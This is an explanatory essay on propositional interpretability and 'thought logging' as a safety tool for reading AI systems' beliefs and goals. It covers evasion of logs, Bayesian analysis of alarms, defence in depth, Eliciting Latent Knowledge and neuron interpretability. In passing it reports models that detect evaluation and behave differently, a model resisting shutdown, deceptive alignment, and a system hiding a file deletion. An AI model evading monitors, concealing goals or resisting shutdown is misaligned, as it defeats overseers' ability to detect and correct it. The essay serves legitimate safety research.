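# The Limits of Propositional Interpretability as a Safety Tool

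## What thought logging is and why safety researchers want it

Propositional interpretability explains an artificial intelligence system by what it believes, wants and intends, and how confident it is. The philosopher David Chalmers named the approach in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and made thought logging a central task. Thought logging means building a second system that reads the first one's internal state and keeps a running list of its beliefs, goals and similar states.

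Propositional interpretability is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI system's internal mechanisms produce its behavior. Some researchers trace algorithms by working out what information passes between which parts of a network. Others look for representations, the internal patterns that stand for things in the world, which may be single concepts such as *Paris* or *sadness*. Researchers in propositional interpretability look for attitudes toward whole propositions, such as the belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is large.

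Safety researchers want to know what a model is aiming at before it is allowed to, for example, run a company's servers. Good behaviour in tests is only partial evidence, since a model that expects a test may behave well for that reason alone. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why his team at the AI company Anthropic has turned towards present-day safety work. As models grow more capable, more of their thinking may not appear in anything they write, so people who monitor only the writing would catch less. And when a model has already done something it should not have, the investigation often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time.

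### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences, but they express one proposition, which is either true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general pattern as "S A that P", with a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Somebody else might have a different attitude, such as doubt or dread, towards the same proposition.

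Explanations of action rely mainly on belief and desire together. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. Neither the belief nor the desire would explain the walk alone. The two attitudes also go wrong in different ways. If the fridge is empty, Sydney was mistaken to think it had beer in it, but not to want one.

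Belief and desire both come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. Strength of desire, or utility, has no obvious absolute scale, and Chalmers suggests that it may come down to preferring one outcome to another. Intention is another attitude, as is supposition, which means taking something as given for the sake of an "if … then" argument without believing it.

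Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using generalized propositional attitudes, states that function as beliefs and goals but don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them. We can say that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without deciding whether it is conscious.

### Activations, weights and written reasoning

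A language model is a neural network, many layers of arithmetic that turn text into numbers and back into text. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay the same between conversations. Its activations are the numbers that each layer computes for a particular piece of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these long lists of numbers to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary text before it answers or acts. Anyone can read it, but it may not match what happens in the activations.

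Philosophers distinguish between occurrent and dispositional attitudes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about them. His belief is occurrent while he is thinking about it and dispositional the rest of the time, when he still holds it but it is inactive. Chalmers places a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A model's belief that Paris is the capital of France would thus remain in the weights during a conversation about plumbing, and appear in the activations once somebody mentioned France. The mapping is rough, but it implies that a tool that reads activations can detect only the thoughts that the present text has prompted.

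### Why a list of concepts is not enough

If a tool finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model, the model might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. This example, from Chalmers, shows why safety researchers need to know which propositions a model represents, not just which concepts are active.

Some current tools identify only individual concepts. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026 to read out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably surfaces the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which is useful for following a calculation. But if the lens returned *kill* and *humans*, a safety team would still have to find out how the model was combining them.

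Safety researchers also need to know a model's attitude to a proposition, such as whether the model believes it or has it as a goal. When a war begins, a model that summarises the news will correctly believe the proposition *a war has begun*. A model that has the same proposition as a goal is an emergency. A model helping a hospital plan for bad years might merely suppose that a war has begun, and drop the supposition a paragraph later. Chalmers also makes this point about discrimination, where an auditor needs to know whether a system believes that lenders often refuse members of a certain group or has their refusal as a goal.

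The attitude matters because it affects what the system will do next. According to what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle, a system that wants an outcome will take the actions it believes will bring that outcome about. An observer who knows only the system's beliefs doesn't know which outcome it is pursuing.

Some safety findings already take the form of a subject, an attitude and a proposition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases, found before the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was released, in which Claude believed that it was being evaluated and did not say so. A finding that the concept *evaluation* was active would have left open whether Claude believed it was being tested, doubted it, or was simply processing a document about tests.

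### What a thought log contains

A thought-logging system takes in the computational facts about another system and outputs a list of that system's attitudes, current and continuing. For a neural network, Chalmers says these facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The thought logger may also need facts about the other system's surroundings, because on the most popular theories the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where water is replaced by a different liquid that is superficially identical to it. A person's exact double there, using the word "water", would be thinking about that liquid.

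Chalmers illustrates it with an ultra-simple log from a game of chess:

| Line | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | To win the game |
| 2 | Judgment, credence 0.8 | That moving the queen to f8 will win it |
| 3 | Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| 4 | Action | The queen moves to f8 |

Line 1 is a goal that doesn't specify a means. Line 2 is an occurrent belief that supplies the means, and its credence of 0.8 leaves a one-in-five chance that the judgment is wrong. In line 3, the system adopts the queen move as a goal in its own right because it has the goal of winning and judges that the move will probably achieve it. Line 4 is the move itself rather than an attitude, and anyone watching the board could have written it down.

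So the log holds three lines that a spectator lacks, and they matter when a move has more than one explanation. If a program's aim were to let a child win and it judged that the queen move loses, its log would have the same line 4 as the one above, but lines 1 and 2 would be the opposite.

Chalmers would like to extend thought logging in two ways. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. In the chess log, it would link lines 1 and 2 to line 3. Mechanism logging would also record the internal mechanisms that produced each attitude, which would be more useful to scientists than to ordinary readers. When he wrote in 2025, researchers had no broad and reliable technique even for thought logging without these extensions, and he expected the work to take decades.

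The form of the entries is much older than language models. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man, Karl, and asked how the interpreter could work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, had allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Each entry in Lewis's answer would have the form "Karl believes (or desires), to degree *d* at time *t*, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in context *c*". The sentence could be in Karl's language or the interpreter's.

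Line 2 of the chess log fits this format easily. At, say, its thirtieth move, the system believes to degree 0.8 the proposition that "If I move my queen to f8, I will win" expresses in the context of this game. Recording the time lets a reader see when a goal appears and when it lapses. The format includes the context because a word like "I" refers to different things depending on who uses it.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later withdrew the statement that Karl's attitudes are all propositional. Karl might believe that he himself is a fool and that Karl is not, and conclude that he is not Karl. His first-person belief therefore differs from a belief about Karl, and the interpreter has to record it as a first-person belief. A chess program that plays both sides raises a similar problem, because White's goal and Black's goal are both "I win", and they cannot both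 come true.

Lewis listed only beliefs and desires, hoping that every other attitude would prove to be some pattern of those two, whereas Chalmers is open to including others. They differ more in purpose. Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, physical facts determine mental ones, and wrote that the problem was "not any real-life task". Some philosophers doubt that the physical facts pick out a single correct list. Chalmers points out that the task comes closer to real life with AI, because researchers can have nearly full knowledge of a network's computational state, which nobody has for a human brain.

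### Why a complete log may never end

A system that believes a proposition *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, *p or q* for every *q*. For example, a system that believes that Paris is the capital of France would also believe that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is cheese. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. It is implausible that the mind stores a separate record of each. More likely, it stores one fact and derives the others when they come up, which makes them implicit beliefs. But how quickly a thinker can derive something is a matter of degree, so no sharp line divides what it implicitly believes from what it could work out with some effort.

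Chalmers offers three ways to shorten the list, and each has a drawback for safety. The log could record only occurrent attitudes, but it would then miss a goal stored in the weights until that goal became active. It could record only the most significant attitudes on some scale, but whoever chooses the scale must decide in advance which thoughts are worrying. Or people could query the system for all attitudes that meet some criterion, such as every goal that concerns its own shutdown, and would learn nothing about matters they did not think to ask about.

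An old example from the philosophy of mind is a problem for all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess computer whose many programmed strategies lead it, almost every time, to try to get its queen out early, though nothing in the program represents that aim. An opponent would do well to assume that getting the queen out early is one of the computer's goals, but a log that drew only on internal representations would have no entry for it.

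### Partial coverage, evasion and what a log can promise

A log can also miss a thought because of the logging method's own limits, even when nothing is working against the method. This is called partial coverage. For example, a natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. The first model writes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run these autoencoders over every token of a long transcript. The log then omits whatever the model being studied was thinking at the skipped tokens, whether harmless or not.

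Evasion occurs when a thought log omits or misreports attitudes because training pressure, or the system itself, works against accurate logging. Training pressure can cause evasion without any planning by the system. Lewis allowed for the human case in one of his principles, which holds that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has "some special reason for deception or secrecy".

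Partial coverage and evasion both leave blanks in a log, but those blanks support very different inferences. Suppose that a log with partial coverage has a one-in-ten chance of catching a certain plan each time the plan is active, and that its misses are independent. The chance that it misses the plan on thirty occasions in a row is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent, so reading more activations makes up for partial coverage even when the log is poor. Under evasion the misses are not independent. Whatever kept the plan out of the log once may well keep it out again, so thirty blanks could be little better as evidence than one, and reading more activations may not help.

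A log that exposes half of all dangerous plans in time to stop them easily lowers the risk of harm, but to guarantee safety it would have to let no dangerous plan past, including those of a system with reason to hide them. Developers mostly aim to lower risk. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), they are adopting defence in depth, a strategy that combines safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one of them fails. An incomplete log can be one of these safeguards. If it misses half of all dangerous plans, and a second safeguard that fails independently misses a fifth, one plan in ten gets past both, compared with one in two for the log alone. Chalmers claims only that propositional interpretability is a very useful tool, and nowhere near a guarantee of safety.

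## The view that a thought log helps but guarantees nothing

Chalmers raises the safety objection to his own project near the end of his paper and answers it in three sentences. He grants that thought-logging offers no guarantee, because a "sophisticated AI system could find many ways to evade thought-logging", but he still considers it useful. He doesn't describe any of these ways. He wrote this in January 2025, in what he called a rough draft.

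Three sentences leave a lot out, but the argument seems to run like this:

1. A thought log guarantees safety only if it leaves out nothing that matters to safety.
2. A sophisticated system could cause the log to leave out something that matters.
3. So a thought log does not guarantee safety.
4. A log that leaves things out can still reveal some dangers.
5. So a thought log is useful anyway.

### What Chalmers argues for and what he assumes

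Chalmers's view seems to depend on the idea that a guarantee requires a log with no relevant gaps, though he never says so. Even a complete log might not be enough, because somebody has to read it in time and act on it, and a record of what a system wants today doesn't show what it will want after another month of training.

Chalmers argues that logs will be incomplete, but mostly because they will leave out endless trivial beliefs that no safety team would need. The halting problem, which he also mentions, could create a more important gap. No general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever, so an interpreter that is itself a program can't know every fact about every other program. If some of a system's attitudes depended on facts of this kind, even an excellent log could miss them. But Chalmers doesn't show that any dangerous goal would depend on such facts.

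*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion from a broader result, Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. The theorem alone doesn't show that deception is undetectable, because it doesn't apply until somebody specifies which property counts as deception and which computations the detector has to cover. The paper also distinguishes a guarantee from evidence about particular systems. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in a model's activations, can supply such evidence even if a guarantee is impossible.

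So the mathematics doesn't establish that a sophisticated system could evade the log. Chalmers assumes it could, without giving an example or estimating how likely evasion is. He can still deny that there is a guarantee as long as nobody can rule out evasion for the log and the system in question. He doesn't claim that a log would usually fail against capable systems, which would require knowing a good deal about what those systems can do.

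The assumption is also in slight tension with Chalmers's reasons for thinking that thought logging is possible, which come from psychosemantics, the theory of what gives mental states their content. Chalmers thinks that if we had a complete theory of this kind, and knew everything about a system's computational state and surroundings, we ought to be able to work out its attitudes. An interpreter in that position would be very hard to fool, because those facts would determine what the system wanted. Evasion must therefore be a problem for real thought loggers, which have to work from partial theories and readings. Chalmers says that nobody is close to a complete theory and that one may not be possible. His three sentences are most plausible as a claim about the tools people are likely to have.

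He argues at much greater length that a log would be useful. Most of the paper explains why it matters what a system believes and wants, and he finds that existing methods already recover some of this. But his argument also assumes that real warnings would stand out from false ones. If a log flagged every system as dangerous, it would include all the dangerous ones but wouldn't help anyone tell them from the safe ones.

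### Nanda's fuller case

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came to much the same view and explained why in May 2025. He was responding to the argument, which he once accepted, that developers must rely on interpretability to find out whether they can trust an AI system. According to this argument, a deceptive system can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda agrees that what a system says is weak evidence, but he objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

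Interpretability tools produce errors even when nothing is working against them. They recover only part of what a network represents, and researchers can misread that part. In July 2025, Nanda gave the interviewer Rob Wiblin an example. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so it looked as if a new belief had replaced the old one. But later work found odd errors in the model's answers. If someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. Nanda's explanation is that an edit like this can add a very loud record about Rome, which drowns out the record about Paris without deleting it. A thought log based on the original interpretation would have wrongly recorded the Paris belief as gone.

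Researchers also can't look up a model's true goal to check whether they have identified it correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how explanations can fall short even for networks that only do group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the algorithm that the networks had learned. A year later another team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and then a third team showed that both were incomplete. All three teams did careful work, and a language model is far more complicated than these networks.

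Nanda thinks it is especially hard to prove that deception is absent. It is unclear whether a team would have to understand 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of a model to do so. Models seem to have some tidy structure and a long tail of messy special-case rules. He guesses that anything as important as deception belongs to the tidy part, but he can't be sure. Barez and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical team that reports finding "no deception circuit". A circuit is a set of connected parts that does a particular job. If the team examined only 30 percent of the model's computations, the circuit may be in the other 70 percent. They recommend that researchers say exactly where they looked and claim nothing about the rest.

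These points matter mainly because Nanda doesn't think any other method is reliable. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, also have serious problems. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that models are already good at detecting when someone is testing them, and that they sometimes behave differently when they do. He doesn't expect any method to guarantee that a neural network isn't deceptive, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

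He instead recommends combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability. To be useful, an interpretability method has to detect some problems and fail in at least partly different cases from the other safeguards, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than they are.

Nanda's claim applies only to high reliability, which he tentatively puts at a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He is more hopeful about the powerful systems that come before that, and told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. He also admits that his claim is a forecast, which could be wrong if developers change how they train models or if a very large number of AI systems do the research. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that already choose and run interpretability tools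 on their own. So far the tools have helped less than one might hope, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a set of audits in which black-box tools did better.

His team has since changed its research to match. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where researchers can measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, adjusting the activations of a Claude Sonnet model had worked better than more complex methods.

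Newer tools haven't changed Nanda's mind about reliability. He contributed to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses to Anthropic's work on the J-lens. He was enthusiastic, and his team reproduced the main findings on another company's model. He expects the lens to help auditors by suggesting hypotheses they might not have thought of. But he doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives. He says basically no existing interpretability technique does better in this respect.

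### What silence is worth and what an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers helps show how a thought log could be useful without guaranteeing anything. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new AI system has a dangerous hidden goal. The developer runs a thought log that raises an alarm for 90 percent of systems with such a goal and 1 percent of systems without one.

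Among 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the log would raise an alarm for 90 of them. It would also raise a false alarm for 9 of the 900 safe systems. Of the 99 systems with alarms, 90 would be dangerous, so an alarm means the chance of danger is about 91 percent. Only 10 of the other 901 systems would be dangerous, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee of safety.

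Now suppose that evasion cuts the log's detection rate from 90 percent to 20 percent and changes nothing else.

| Per 1,000 systems | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that set off an alarm | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Safe systems that set off an alarm | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 90 in 99, about 91% | 20 in 29, about 69% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 10 in 901, about 1.1% | 80 in 971, about 8.2% |

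An alarm is still serious, since more than two in three are real. But the absence of an alarm is now almost worthless as evidence of safety, because it should lower the developer's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10 percent to 8.2 percent.

The general formulas show where the difference comes from. Let *p* be the chance of danger beforehand, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Then

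- the chance of danger after an alarm is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*);
- the chance of danger after silence is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

An alarm is good evidence of danger mainly because safe systems seldom set one off, which remains true when dangerous systems evade detection. In the example, an alarm is 90 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one without evasion, and 20 times as likely with it. Silence is good evidence of safety only if dangerous systems are seldom silent, and evasion makes them silent more often. Without evasion, a safe system is about ten times as likely as a dangerous one to produce silence (99 percent against 10 percent). With evasion, it is only about 1.2 times as likely (99 percent against 80 percent).

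So evasion reduces the evidential value of the absence of an alarm much faster than that of an alarm. This is the best reason to accept both halves of Chalmers's reply, that a thought log helps and that it guarantees nothing. A guarantee would have to rest on the absence of alarms, while much of a log's usefulness comes from the alarms it raises.

Evasion is still quite harmful. Each alarm remains believable, but there are far fewer of them, and the number of dangerous systems that get past the log rises from 10 to 80. A developer who treats the absence of an alarm as permission to go ahead would be worse off than one who had no log and stayed cautious.

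False positives also make alarms less reliable. If the false alarm rate were 10 percent rather than 1 percent, an alarm would mean a 50 percent chance of danger at the higher detection rate and only about 18 percent at the lower one. The chance of danger without an alarm would change little. Since Nanda expects many false positives from the J-lens, the 1 percent in the example is probably too low for current tools.

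People can investigate an alarm. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that seemed to be preventing its own shutdown, which looked like the self-preserving behaviour that safety researchers worry about. His team read the model's written reasoning and found a harmless explanation. The model was trying to finish some maths problems and had worked out that it couldn't if somebody switched it off. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and its resistance fell to zero. When a log raises no alarm, investigators have no suspicious event to start from.

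The absence of a warning can also be weak evidence of safety even when the model isn't evading detection. Suppose the hypothetical team that examined 30 percent of a model's computations never misses a deception circuit where it looks, and that such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere. The team's detection rate is then 30 percent. With the same 10 percent starting chance of danger and 1 percent false alarm rate, a report of "no deception circuit" lowers that chance only to about 7.3 percent.

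### Combining a log with other safeguards

Defence in depth relies on the idea that, if one safeguard raising no alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, several raising no alarm might be stronger evidence. People often explain it with a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice covers holes in the others. Whether it works depends on whether the safeguards miss the same problems.

Suppose a developer uses a thought log and a behavioural test, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous systems, and stops a release if either raises an alarm. If the two fail independently, the test misses 10 percent of the systems the log missed, so together they miss only 1 percent. But if systems that get past the log also tend to get past the test, so that the test misses 80 percent of them, the two together miss 8 percent, only 2 percentage points fewer than either alone.

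A worse test could help more if its failures were independent of the log's. If it missed half of all dangerous systems, the pair would miss only 5 percent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue on these grounds that researchers should often favour a less reliable technique whose failures are unrelated to those of other techniques. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they failed in exactly the same situations.

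A developer cannot easily tell which of these situations they are in, because researchers usually test safeguards one at a time. In the example, the behavioural test misses 10 percent of dangerous systems whether or not its failures overlap with the log's, so testing it alone would not reveal an overlap. The developer needs to know how often the test catches dangerous systems that the log missed.

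*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites probes that distinguished deceptive from honest answers by the language model Llama-3.3-70B with scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the deception was also visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. Someone reading the text might have caught the same cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the probes would add to careful reading.

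The arrangement of the safeguards also matters. To limit costs, Nanda suggests using cheap probes first and running a more expensive check only when a probe raises an alarm. He told 80,000 Hours that monitoring that doubled the cost of running Google's Gemini models would double the budget for running them. But a dangerous system that gets past the probe never reaches the second check. If each stage independently misses 10 percent of dangerous systems, the two together miss 19 percent, compared with 1 percent if both checked every system and either could raise the alarm. Requiring both to agree does make false alarms much rarer. If each stage has a 1 percent false alarm rate and these errors are also independent, the combined rate is 0.01 percent. A developer who wanted to catch more dangerous systems could also send some of the cases the probe didn't flag to the expensive check.

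Dung and Mai have made a first attempt to assess how likely different AI safety methods are to fail together. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or collusion between systems. Their example of interpretability is representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then alter them. Their results apply to a thought log only by analogy, because representation engineering isn't thought logging and they set monitoring aside. They also call the analysis highly exploratory.

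Only two of the seven conditions are likely to defeat representation engineering: systems generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways, or deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share human goals, appears early in training. Dung and Mai, citing Nanda in support, conclude that interpretability deserves a place in defence in depth because its weaknesses differ from those of other methods.

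But how much a thought log helps depends on which other safety methods it is combined with. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly, is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, including both of those that defeat representation engineering. Adding interpretability to human feedback would therefore cover three weaknesses but leave early deception uncovered. People most want a thought log for detecting early deception, but this is also where a clean log and good behaviour are most likely to mislead together.

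Debate looks like a better partner for representation engineering because, in Dung and Mai's analysis, the two share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation from safety training. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who won, which gives each system a reason to expose the other's deception. But debate was much less developed than human feedback when Dung and Mai wrote in October 2025, and they knew of no highly capable general system that used it.

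## The view that reading thoughts could give strong assurance

Combining safeguards is partly a way to cope with an unreliable log of a model's thoughts. Some researchers have hoped for a reliable one, because developers can examine a neural network in ways that nobody can examine a person.

Developers have every weight of a system and can record every activation. As Chalmers points out, they can also find out what the system would do under different conditions. For example, they can run the same conversation a thousand times and change a single weight or activation to see what difference it makes, which a detective can't do with a suspect.

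Reading a model's internal state also doesn't require the model's cooperation. A system that lies about something usually has to keep track of the truth. For example, a model hiding that it has deleted a file needs to represent the deletion somewhere, or it might offer to open the file. If developers could read that state correctly, they would learn about the deletion however good the lie was.

### How the facts about a network could fix its thoughts

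Whether anyone could read such a state correctly depends on what makes it a thought about one thing rather than another. Most theories in psychosemantics, the field that studies this question, explain what a state is about by either its causes or its effects.

According to information-based theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so a unit that fires when a network is shown a cat, and rarely otherwise, represents cats. Philosophers disagree about which conditions are relevant, and anyone designing a thought log would have to choose between their answers. Suppose the unit fired only for cats during training but now fires for foxes too. If the training conditions are the relevant ones, the unit still represents cats and its response to foxes is an error, but if present conditions are, it represents something like *cat or fox* and there is no error.

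According to use-based theories, what a state represents depends on what it does. If researchers amplify a pattern of activity and the system starts talking about cats or seeking them out, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. The belief-desire-action principle is also use-based. Goals seem to need a use-based theory. A chess program has the goal of winning even in games it loses, so the goal can't get its content by correlating with victory.

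Neither kind of theory seems to be enough alone. Chalmers thinks theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for abstract concepts, but often leave several interpretations open. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, now combine the two.

If somebody completed such a theory, a developer could work out a system's attitudes from its computational state and surroundings. The system's honesty wouldn't matter, because the developer wouldn't be relying on what the system says about itself.

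Chalmers concedes that we may never have a complete theory, but he expects at least partial ones, limited to certain AI systems or certain attitudes, and thinks AI will be a good testbed for them. Which part comes first matters for safety, because an auditor with a theory that covered perception but not goals could tell what a model had noticed but not what it was trying to do.

The halting problem, his other concession, would limit thought logging only if some attitudes depended on whether a system halts. This seems unlikely for occurrent attitudes in a standard language model, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and then stops. The problem is more serious for any attitude that consists in what a system would do if it ran indefinitely.

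### Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the worst case

Much of the demand for a way to read an AI's thoughts even in the worst case comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in December 2021. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show, and its owners approve plans that keep the diamond on the screen. But a thief could tamper with the camera and take the diamond without changing the picture. The system might know the diamond was gone while its owners saw nothing wrong.

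The owners could try to train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions by reading the system's internal state. They would have to train it on cases where they already knew the answers, and two different kinds of reporter could answer all of those correctly. One would translate the information in the system's internal state, and the other would report what a person watching the screen would believe. Their answers would differ only when that person would be wrong, which is when the owners most need the right answer.

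This complicates the hopeful case because even if the guarding system in the example doesn't lie and its owners can inspect all its activations, they may still end up with a reporter whose answers match what they already think. With a complete psychosemantic theory, they could determine which reporter was right. ARC was looking for a training method that would produce the right one without such a theory.

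ARC also set a very high standard. One researcher would propose a method, and another would try to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it failed. For example, the system might think in concepts that people don't have, which would make a faithful translation hard to write. Chalmers similarly says that a thought log may need new notation for propositions that no human language can express.

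In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but nobody solved the problem. ARC then turned to what it calls heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain a network's behaviour formally but less strictly than a proof would. ARC hopes to use them to detect when a model produces a familiar-looking result for an unfamiliar reason, as when the diamond is on the screen only because somebody has tampered with the camera. People could then investigate without first translating the model's thoughts.

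Researchers still seem far from a method that works in the worst case. In October 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a less demanding target with a date. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would be very likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He considered this urgent because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he found it basically unacceptable for people to know so little about how it worked.

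Amodei thought recent progress made the goal realistic. Researchers had found millions of concepts inside models and had begun to trace how models connect them. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Meeting this target would still not provide a guarantee, because it covers only "most" problems. A tool that always caught nine kinds of problem out of ten, and never caught the tenth, would arguably meet it. Running the tool more often wouldn't help it catch the tenth kind. If that kind was a concealed goal, developers would have strong assurance about the other nine but would still miss the problem that worried them most.

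### Cammarata's hypothesis that most neurons are legible

Much of the pessimism about understanding a whole network comes from how messy its neurons (the small units in its layers) look. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers who accept this usually train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. They study that model instead of the original network, so they miss whatever it fails to reproduce.

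In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples while at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. More generally, he thinks a neuron starts by responding to one thing and later comes to respond to related things as well. In one example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think these responses were unrelated.

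In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues now estimate that about 90 percent have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. (They count a neuron's two directions of activity separately.) Cammarata warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much attention researchers give to weak activity. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

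His evidence from image models is clearer. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense when researchers first studied them. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, but he didn't find that neurons had begun to combine cars with unrelated things.

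Chris Potts of Stanford University told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay was little more than a hunch, and Nanda didn't think it changed the big picture. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote, followed in November. It found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Goodfire had a commercial interest in positive results, since it had been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

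Support from outside the company is therefore worth more. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a fact may depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

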